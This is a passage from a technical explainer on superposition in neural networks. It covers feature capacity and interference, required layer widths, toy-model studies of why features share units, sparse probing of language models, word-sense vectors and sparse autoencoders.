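Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + … + (wᵢ · wₙ)²].

Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity the feature's dimensionality, because it can be thought of as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 if the feature's direction overlaps with no other, and it falls as overlaps increase. The two features on one axis each have a capacity of 1/2, and the three features in a plane each have 2/3.

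The capacities in a layer sum to at most m. Each row of the table of dot products can be treated as a vector in n dimensions, and Cᵢ is then the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th axis. All n rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, so this squared cosine is at most the squared length of the axis's projection onto the subspace. The squared lengths of all n projections sum to the subspace's dimension, which is at most m. In both small examples, the sum equals m (2 × 1/2 = 1 and 3 × 2/3 = 2).

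If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i and its projection reading. This is why the linear decoder for two features on one axis cannot exceed an R² of 1/2. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average capacity is at most 0.041, so projection readings correlate only weakly with most features. But capacity is a poor guide to how well nonlinear decoders work. The ReLU decoder reached an R² of 0.99 for features with a capacity of 1/2, and nonlinear decoders can also read low-capacity features accurately at larger scales.

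### Signal and interference

If every direction has length 1, the projection reading of feature i splits into two parts:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all features j other than i.

The first part is the signal, and the sum is the interference. A transformer rescales its activation vectors, but this does not improve the reading, because it multiplies signal and interference by the same factor.

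For random directions, the typical size of the interference follows from two steps:

1. Each overlap has a typical size of 1/√m. One can rotate the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis, and wᵢ · wⱼ is then simply the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of the m coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m.
2. Suppose that k other features are active, each with value 1. The interference is then the sum of k overlaps, which are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their variances add up to k/m.

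The typical interference is therefore

√(k/m).

With m = 4,096 and k = 64, the typical interference is √(64/4,096) = 0.125, against a signal of 1. If all 64 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 64 × 1/64 = 1, as much as the signal itself. The interference is smaller because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel, which depends on the active features being unrelated to one another. A later section covers correlated features.

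Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out the exact distribution of the readings for random directions with normally distributed entries. Readings of inactive features have mean 0 and variance k/m. Readings of active features have mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/m, which is slightly larger because the directions differ a little in length. In the example, both groups have a spread of about 0.125.

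The two groups are far enough apart to distinguish easily, but the capacity, and with it the R² of a linear reading, is only about 0.04 because any given feature is almost always inactive. If 64 of 100,000 features are active on a typical input, each is active with probability p = 0.00064, and its variance is also about 0.00064. The interference is present on every input and has a variance of 0.0156, about 24 times as much. Over many inputs, the modest error in every linear reading outweighs the signal from the few inputs where the feature is active. A decoder that sets small readings to zero removes most of that error.

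### Removing interference with a bias

A neuron in the next layer can filter out most interference by adding a negative bias before its ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs ReLU(wᵢ · h − 0.5), which is zero for any reading up to 0.5. That threshold is four times the typical interference. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, an inactive feature's reading exceeds the threshold about once in 30,000 times.

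With 100,000 features, that still means about three false alarms per input. Because nearly all features are inactive, moving the threshold closer to the active group reduces the total number of errors. A threshold of 0.6 gives an average of 0.08 false alarms and 0.04 missed features per input.

The bias has costs for the features that are present:

- It shrinks their values. With a bias of −0.6, a feature with value 1 comes out at about 0.4. The next weights can multiply by 2.5 to restore it, but they then also multiply the interference that remains on top of the signal, from 0.125 to about 0.31.
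- It distorts values other than 1. After the same subtraction and multiplication, a feature with value 2 comes out at 3.5.
- It deletes weak features. A feature with value 0.5 usually stays below the threshold and disappears.

Bias and ReLU therefore suit features that are clearly on or off better than features whose exact strength matters.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the whole procedure in a small example with 50 features in 25 dimensions. Every pair of feature directions overlaps by +1/7 or −1/7, which meets the Welch bound. Six features are active, each with value 1. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of six overlaps, so it cannot exceed 6/7. For the input they chose, all six active features have readings above 6/7. Adding a bias of −6/7 and applying a ReLU leaves only those six nonzero, and multiplying by 7/3 brings them back to around 1.

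Other sets of six would fail, because negative overlaps can pull an active feature's reading below 6/7. With three active features, the method works for every set, because an inactive reading is at most 3/7 and an active one is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. With four, an inactive reading can be as high as 4/7 and an active one as low as 4/7, so no threshold can separate the groups in the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that three is the maximum for these directions. A decoder may thus be able to read many more active features on a typical input than it can on every input.

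### How wide a layer has to be

Results about the required width can seem to conflict because they assume different decoders and different sets of active features. The table lists the main results, ignoring constant factors.

| Decoder | Width needed | Inputs covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k², times logarithms | Every set of k active features | Directions chosen for the purpose; values between −1 and 1; some error allowed |
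| One linear map | k log n | Any one set, with high probability | Random directions, independent of the active features and their values |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | k log n | Nearly all random sets | On/off features, active independently; evenly spread directions with small overlaps |
| Sparse optimization | k log(n/k) | Every set of k active features | Known directions that nearly preserve the lengths of sparse combinations |

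#### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. A sufficient width follows from the random directions above. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can produce a total interference of at most ε, even if all their overlaps have the same sign. Putting μ = ε/k into the earlier calculation gives a width of about

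4k² ln n / ε².

For 100,000 features, five of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, this is about 4,600 dimensions. With 64 active features, it is about 750,000, which is more than the 100,000 needed to give every feature its own dimension. The guarantee is useful only when very few features are active together.

Garg and colleagues prove that no design can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k), even if the decoder reads along directions vᵢ that differ from the feature directions wⱼ. Their proof uses the table of dot products vᵢ · wⱼ, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. In m dimensions the table has rank at most m, and Noga Alon proved that a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have sizeable entries elsewhere. Applying his theorem to every large enough group of features shows that each group contains a pair that interferes by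 more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connections, then implies that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly those k features active produces an error above ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid this limit. If the output for an on/off feature is positive exactly when the feature is active, then the reading before the ReLU must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A threshold on that linear reading would therefore detect the feature just as well. In the example of two features on one axis, the ReLU made the recovered values more accurate, but a threshold of 1/2 on h already separates inputs with only the first feature from inputs without it.

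Garg and colleagues also show that each feature direction only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions along which the decoder reads the *other* features. The feature directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to each other, although this is commonly assumed. For example, one can start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add the same long vector a to all the feature directions and another long vector b to all the reading directions. The decoder can still read everything accurately if a and b barely overlap with each other or with the original directions, even though all the feature directions are now similar to each other, as are all the reading directions. If the vectors must have length 1 and the readings must be nearly exact, the feature directions do have to be nearly orthogonal to each other.

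#### One linear map for typical inputs

The k² comes from inputs on which all the interference has the same sign. If the directions are random and have nothing to do with which features are active, most of it cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of

(2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

is then enough to keep every reading's interference below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100,000 features, 64 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 8,600 dimensions, compared with 750,000 for the guarantee that covers every set.

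Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions. A calculation that treats the interference as normally distributed predicted the failure rates well when failures were rare. The formula itself is somewhat conservative. If the activations also contain independent noise, its variance adds to that of the interference, so a layer with less interference can tolerate more noise.

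In Vompa's proof, the directions are random and the active set can be any set fixed in advance. A trained network uses one fixed set of directions for many inputs, so the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues matches it more closely. They treat the directions as fixed and assume that each feature is active independently. If the directions are evenly spread and their overlaps are small, a bias and a ReLU find exactly the active features with high probability for k up to order m/log n. If the method has to work for every active set, k can only be of order √m. Neither proof covers features that tend to occur together, as features of real text do.

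#### Sparse optimization

A more powerful decoder finds a single list of feature values that explains the whole activation vector. The best-known method, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the vector. This list tends to have few active features.

The directions at 120 degrees show how this method differs from reading each feature separately. When red and green both have value 1, a ReLU returned 1/2 for each. The lists that produce the same vector are (1, 1, 0) and any list made by adding the same amount to all three of its values. If values cannot be negative, the method chooses (1, 1, 0), which has the smallest total and is correct. Without that restriction, it would choose (0, 0, −1). For the salmon pink, it returns dark red in either case, because dark red is the simplest colour that produces the same vector.

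In 2006, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in a series of papers that basis pursuit can recover all sets of k active values exactly with a width of order

k log(n/k).

They studied *compressed sensing*, the reconstruction of sparse signals from few measurements. For 64 active features out of 100,000, k ln(n/k) is about 470, and the required width is a moderate constant times that. The method needs far less width than a linear map because it corrects for interference. For example, once a decoder has detected that a text is a recipe, it can calculate how much the cooking feature adds to the French reading and subtract that amount. Some related methods repeatedly pick the feature with the strongest reading, subtract its contribution from the activation vector and read again.

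The guarantee requires that the decoder know the feature directions and that these have the *restricted isometry property*. In a common version of the theorem, the squared length of any combination of up to 2k directions must be within about 41% of what it would be if the directions were at right angles. Random directions have this property with high probability if the layer is wide enough. Spacing the directions evenly does not ensure it, since three directions at 120 degrees to each other are as far apart as they can be but add up to zero.

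Elhage and colleagues point out that one layer of a network cannot run a search of this kind, because it has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. They therefore treat the compressed-sensing width as an upper limit on how much superposition to expect. Several layers together could do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement decoders that improve their estimates step by step, so a model might use features that a linear probe reads poorly. The proof does not show that trained models do so. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the width at which small trained models with single-layer decoders begin to represent all their features also grows like k log(n/k).

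### Why the number of features is not exponential in practice

If k is fixed, all these results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. But in a real network, k would probably grow as well, because a model that represents more properties of a text will usually find more of them present. Elhage and colleagues worked out what happens if each feature is active with a fixed probability p. Then k is about pn, and the compressed-sensing width becomes proportional to

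p · n · ln(1/p).

The number of features is now only proportional to the width, and sparsity determines how many fit in each dimension. If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, the limit per dimension is 1/[p ln(1/p)], up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, about 22 features fit in each dimension when p is 1%, and about 145 when p is 0.1%.

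## Why training makes features share units

A layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions, but training may not produce a layer that does. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures its errors. Features therefore end up sharing dimensions only if sharing lowers the loss, or if training gets stuck before separating them. Most of what researchers know about the first possibility started with studies of networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

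### A network that has to compress

In the main experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a network receives n feature values, squeezes them into m dimensions and tries to reproduce them. It stores feature i along a vector wᵢ and reads it from the activation vector h as

ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a bias. Training chooses the biases and the vectors wᵢ, including their lengths, so a dropped feature is one whose vector has shrunk to nearly zero. The loss is the average squared error of the readings, with each feature's error multiplied by its *importance*. The importance stands for how much a feature would matter to a real task, as floppy ears matter to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. Each feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

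A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored more of them when each was active less often. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active on 20% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, showed the same progression, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions.

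A version without the ReLU never shared. It kept the m most important features at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks. For equally important features, the loss without a ReLU behaves like

Σ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different features. The first sum penalises missing features and the second penalises interference. If two features compete for one dimension, dropping one of them costs 1. Storing them along +1 and −1 brings the first sum to 0 but the second to 2, so sharing loses.

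As the previous section showed, with a ReLU such a pair interferes only on inputs where both features are active. As the features become rarer, these inputs become rarer much faster.

### Three outcomes with sharp boundaries

For two on/off features in one dimension, the previous section found that dropping one costs p and sharing costs 2p². Suppose now that the second feature is I times as important as the first. Dropping the less important one costs p times the smaller of 1 and I, and sharing costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore better when

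p < min(1, I) / (1 + I).

The threshold is 1/2 for equally important features and 1/11, or about 0.09, if one is ten times as important as the other. Two rare features share the dimension. If both are common, the more important one gets the dimension to itself and the other is not represented.

The best solution changes abruptly as p varies. When the two features are equally important, sharing and dropping give the same loss at p = 1/2, but the loss from sharing is rising twice as fast there. The two loss curves therefore cross, and the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 as p falls below 1/2. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, as when ice melts.

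Elhage and colleagues checked this by training ten networks at each combination of p, from 1 down to 0.01, and relative importance, from 0.1 to 10. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, with sharp borders. The thresholds differ from those above because the feature values in their experiment vary between 0 and 1. They also found sharp regions with three features in two dimensions.

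The simple comparison omits a fourth outcome. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for the same network without biases, in which two important, common features can both end up with a weight of about 0.71. The layer then stores only their sum and reconstructs each feature as half that sum. If both features are always active, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one. The features share a dimension, but no decoder can separate them, so this is not superposition.

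*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives each feature its own probability of being active. It distinguishes a partial phase, in which the network stores more than m features but leaves some out, from a full phase, in which it stores them all. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with two, four and eight features per dimension and found that sharing became dominant at lower sparsity in the more crowded layers.

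In some of the second study's very sparse runs, features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, although there was room for all of them. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few batches of training data, so the network learns them slowly. A partly trained network can therefore look like a fully trained network that uses superposition.

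### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study sharing without differences in importance, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of p instead of falling smoothly, because the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

The reason is probably geometric. Removing positive interference, unlike negative interference, requires a bias, which has drawbacks of its own. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps entirely, and only sets of opposite pairs reach that limit. With more than two features per dimension, a network must therefore either tolerate some positive interference or use a bias to remove it.

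Feature capacity, the share of a dimension that each feature gets, clustered at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons would spread out on a sphere. For five electrons, the solution is two pyramids joined at a triangular base. A network that stores five features this way gives 2/3 of a dimension to each corner of the triangle and 1/2 to each of the two tips, for a total of 3 dimensions. The tips lie on a line perpendicular to the triangle, so features at the tips and features at the corners never interfere with each other.

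Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral Superposition* why such separate groups appear. Across 3,200 training runs, the networks used nearly all of the available capacity, and the researchers proved that full use forces features into such groups. The proof uses the matrix F = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ, which gives the features' total squared length along each direction. In the example with five features, F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line of the tips. When the feature directions have length 1, each feature's capacity is the inverse of its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for the tips.

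In general, a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by a weighted average of F's eigenvalues, where each weight is the fraction of the feature's squared length that lies in the corresponding eigenspace. The inverse of this average is never larger than the weighted average of the inverses. If the features span the layer, using the average of the inverses instead would make the capacities add up to exactly m. The true total can therefore reach m only if each feature lies in a single eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace then form a group, and different groups are at right angles.

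The shapes also change abruptly when features differ. Five equally important features with p = 0.05 form a pentagon in two dimensions. If one of them becomes slightly rarer, the others move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement puts the other four in two opposite pairs and drops the rare one. Training often ended in the worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each network several times and kept the best.

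They thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their network. They seem right to be cautious, since a similar network with a different task does not produce the small shapes.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource that a network divides among features. Extra capacity should go wherever it lowers the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would therefore lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared level at full capacity, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero.

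If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before, the network does better by spreading capacity over several features, which then share units. If each increase helps more, it does better by giving some features full capacity and the rest none.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that has to output a weighted sum of squared feature values, v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², using only m units that square their inputs. Here vᵢ measures the importance of feature i. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

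(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

κ is the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value. It is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is nonzero with a small probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p. As κ grows, errors in representing features matter more relative to interference.

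If λ is the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension, the network ignores features with an importance below

2λ / (κ − 1).

Features share units when their importance is between the two thresholds. The thresholds coincide when the kurtosis κ is 3, and no features share units at that value or below. Features with values of +1 and −1 can therefore share units only if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, κ is 100, and every feature whose importance is between 2% and 100% of the upper threshold shares units.

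A sufficiently important feature keeps its own dimension however sparse the features are. With six features and three units, a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the others does so at any kurtosis. Trained networks gave a phase diagram similar to the calculated one, but their shared features formed one large block instead of separate triangles or pentagons.

The budget argument applies to other networks more readily than the kurtosis threshold of 3, which depends on squared activations, squared error and independent features. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues describe a network that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with 50 units. When trained on squared error, it handles half the features and drops the rest. Losses that use a higher power of the error penalize large errors more heavily, and networks trained on them spread the error over all the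 features.

### From shared dimensions to shared units

In the first experiments, the layer that stores the features has no nonlinearity. Like a transformer's residual stream, it has no privileged basis, so its units can be polysemantic without superposition.

Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the stored activations as well, so that individual units would have their own meaning. With ten features and five units, each unit served a single feature when p was at least about 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each had their own unit, and the next three shared two. At p = 0.08 and below, all five units were polysemantic. Here polysemantic units do result from a shortage of dimensions. The setup is somewhat artificial, though, because the ReLU doesn't help the network, and where possible training shifts the units into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect.

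Chance can produce polysemantic units even when there are enough units for every feature, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). The weights start out random, so which unit has the largest weight for a given feature is a matter of chance. Training tends to strengthen each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activity (a form of *regularization*) reduces all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until a single unit represents the feature. Two features that start with their largest weights on the same unit can end up sharing it.

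Two features start with the same favourite unit with probability 1/m. About half the time their weights on it have the same sign, and interference drives them apart. Otherwise the signs are opposite, the output ReLU hides the interference, and the features stay together. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

n²/(4m).

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 units in a layer of 256 and still about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers between these sizes matched it well.

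In those experiments only one feature was active at a time, so an opposite pair caused no interference. If the two features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separating them, and the count would probably fall. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise inside the network can produce such units.

Noise can also favour sharing by making redundancy useful. During training, *dropout* switches off a random fraction of units so that the network doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, point out that a code without redundancy loses information at every layer with dropout. If dropout removes 20% of units in each of ten layers, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original capacity survives. An error-correcting code could in principle keep 80% by spreading each feature over several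 units. If there are too few units for separate groups, the groups overlap.

Redundant coding is almost the reverse of compression, since the network uses extra units for each feature and can store less in total. Marshall and Kirchner found that activations in image networks trained with more dropout varied mainly along fewer directions, as one would expect from a redundant code. They did not identify the code itself, so the evidence is indirect.

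*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) adds that overlapping codes may be easier to find. Suppose four features each use four of sixteen units. There are about 11 trillion ways to do this, and only one in about 174,000 avoids all overlap. If many of the overlapping choices work well enough, training will probably find one of them. The count alone doesn't prove this, because training does not pick solutions at random.

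### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on a practically unlimited supply of random inputs. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of network trained on a fixed set of T examples. The inputs had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and the network had only two hidden dimensions.

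When the number of training examples, T, was small, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network represented each example as a feature, using 2/T of a dimension for each. Examples are well suited to sharing dimensions because two of them never appear at once. With 30 examples, neighbouring corners are 12 degrees apart, so an example's neighbour produces a reading 98% as large as the example itself does. A negative bias can cut off everything up to that level, and long weight vectors can magnify the remaining 2%.

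When T was large, the network instead stored five features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate values of T, the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern called *double descent*. The network switched to storing features at about 5,000 examples in the original experiment and 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn, and neither the original team nor Jermyn could explain the difference.

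Jermyn also varied the sparsity and found that the networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, which would be 10,000 examples for p = 0.001. This rule was less exact in networks with more dimensions. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights did not move the switching point.

Repeating an example can bring memorization back. In a set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times displaced one of the five features. Roughly, learning a feature helps on the Tp examples that contain it, while memorizing an example that appears R times helps with about np features each time, or Rnp in total. The network should therefore memorize the example when R is larger than about T/n, whatever the sparsity. Jermyn measured a threshold of about 0.4 T/n when T/n was large, though small data sets needed more than T/n repeats.

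### Telling the causes apart

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several of these causes as competing hypotheses about polysemantic neurons, but more than one can operate in the same network. The hypotheses predict different effects from changing the network or its training.

| Cause | Do feature directions overlap? | Can it occur with a unit for every feature? | What should reduce it |
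|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Yes | No | A wider layer |
| Chance at the start of training | Yes, in opposite pairs | Yes | A much wider layer |
| Redundancy against noise | Not necessarily | Yes | Training without the noise |
| Rotated axes | No | Yes | Choosing axes along the features |
| Many overlapping solutions | Yes | Yes | Starting from a solution without overlap |

In small networks, the clearest way to test why units become polysemantic is to vary the width. If a shortage of dimensions is the only cause, polysemantic units should disappear once there is one unit per feature, whereas if chance is responsible, doubling the width should only halve their number. This test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows how many features it has.

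A more practical test is to retrain the network from a different random start. If features share units by chance, the pairings should change each time, whereas a shortage of units should often pair the same kinds of features. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put features that never occur together in opposite directions.

Overlap can also be useful in itself. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions to save space from those that share them because they are related. The days of the week may lie in one plane because their cyclic order matters, and a wider layer would not necessarily separate them. Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

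## What interpretability research finds in trained networks

In the small networks of the previous section, researchers chose the features and could read their directions off the weights. Nobody has a list of features for a network trained on photographs or internet text, so researchers have to find the features while working out how the network stores them. They first studied single neurons and later moved to directions that combine many neurons.

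### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

Researchers usually study a neuron by running many inputs through the network and looking at the ones that activate it most. The image classifier InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that the online journal Distill could invite researchers to go through them one by one.

One of these neurons, a standard example since *Zoom In*, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Others seem to respond to only one thing. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons, each of which responds most strongly to curves of a certain orientation. Together they cover all orientations, much like the coarse codes discussed earlier. The researchers tested these neurons with artificial images and sorted ordinary photographs by how strongly they activated each neuron. Weak responses came from edges and angles, which resemble curves,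 so any unrelated second function must be rare.

Some neurons in language models respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Black and colleagues show a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

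Examples like these are weak evidence for superposition, because neurons can also be polysemantic by chance or because the network's features are rotated relative to its neurons. The examples also don't show how the network represents any particular feature. Researchers can learn more by starting from a feature and testing how many neurons it takes to detect it.

### Sparse probing of language models

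*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested how many neurons are needed to detect each of over 100 features, including the language of a document, parts of speech, and facts about people. It used sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use at most q neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied q from 256 down to 1. A feature that a probe detects well with q = 1 may have its own neuron, while a feature that needs a larger q is probably spread across several.

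Some of the features were compound words such as "social security", which means something different from its parts. For each of 21 compounds, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word without the other. They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly on the test data. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

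The researchers then added up the activations of three such neurons from the same layer. Each neuron responds to "social security" but also to many other phrases, some more strongly. The sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. This works because the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. If all three neurons output 1 for "social security", and for an unrelated phrase one outputs 2 and the others output 0, the sum is 3 for "social security" and 2 for the unrelated phrase.

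Two-word phrases suit such a code well because only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere with one another by being present together. Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. In an idealised network that stores phrases this way, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases to filter out partial matches. This combination was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

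By contrast, some features that describe a whole document seem to have dedicated neurons, mostly in middle layers. The researchers found such neurons for French text, for code in the programming language Go, and for documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%, so a large model may also represent French outside a neuron dedicated to it.

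It is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and a rare second feature could go unnoticed. Fewer than half of another neuron's activations came from the titles of scientific papers and the rest came from section headings, yet it had an F1 score above 0.95 as a title detector. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The score was high because the test data used randomly chosen words, few of which were in headings.

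Conversely, a feature that takes several neurons to detect is not necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes might need several neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each sport, with only one active for a given athlete. Even neurons that are active together may represent separate features, as when neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" all respond to a living female soccer player. The compound-word neurons, such as the three for "social security", are better evidence of superposition because they are active together and each also responds to unrelated phrases.

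Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but individual features varied widely. Some gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, and others barely changed. A feature can also split, so a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Word senses as sums of directions

Since many features have no neuron of their own, researchers also look for directions in the whole activation space. An early success concerned word embeddings. The word "tie" gets a single vector even though it can mean an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately

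v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing sense) + α₂v(match sense) + α₃v(fastening sense),

where each sense has the vector it would have received as a separate word, and each weight is the fraction of occurrences with that sense.

They derived this from a simple model of text in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of its average context, which is the average of the vectors of the words around it. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and 30% are about sport, its average context is 70% clothing context and 30% sport context, and the linear function preserves these proportions in the word's vector.

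To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two known meanings and trained new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs and GloVe, a common embedding method, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted ones. The average was still 0.77 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary. Two unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.06, so the formula holds well, though not exactly.

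The researchers then tried to find the senses without being told what they were. They looked for a set of directions such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. About 2,000 directions worked best in a space of 300 dimensions. The five directions for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and such mistakes are common among a word's weaker directions. About 100 of the 2,000 directions had no apparent meaning.

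Two checks suggest that most of the other directions are more than an artifact of the method. When the researchers ran the method again from different random starts, they found largely the same directions. They also tested it on 200 ambiguous words, mixing each word's true senses with other senses to make a list of 20. When the method picked four senses per word, 65% of its picks were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

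These results are good evidence for many overlapping, meaningful directions, since 2,000 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in 300 dimensions. However, the vector for "tie" contains all of the word's senses, whatever the sentence is about. A language model also has to represent, in its activations, which sense applies and everything else it has inferred from the text.

### Sparse autoencoders

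A *sparse autoencoder* applies the same idea to activations. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. Its encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry from the activation vector h,

zⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ · h + cⱼ),

and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a constant plus the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value zⱼ. If the directions have length 1, training minimises the average of

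|h − rebuilt h|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many entries or large values. Training uses no feature labels. Researchers often call the entries "features", but they still need to find out whether an entry matches something the network itself uses, so "entry" is the safer word.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues also got good results on small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

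It was unclear whether dictionary learning would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Entries in use |
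|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
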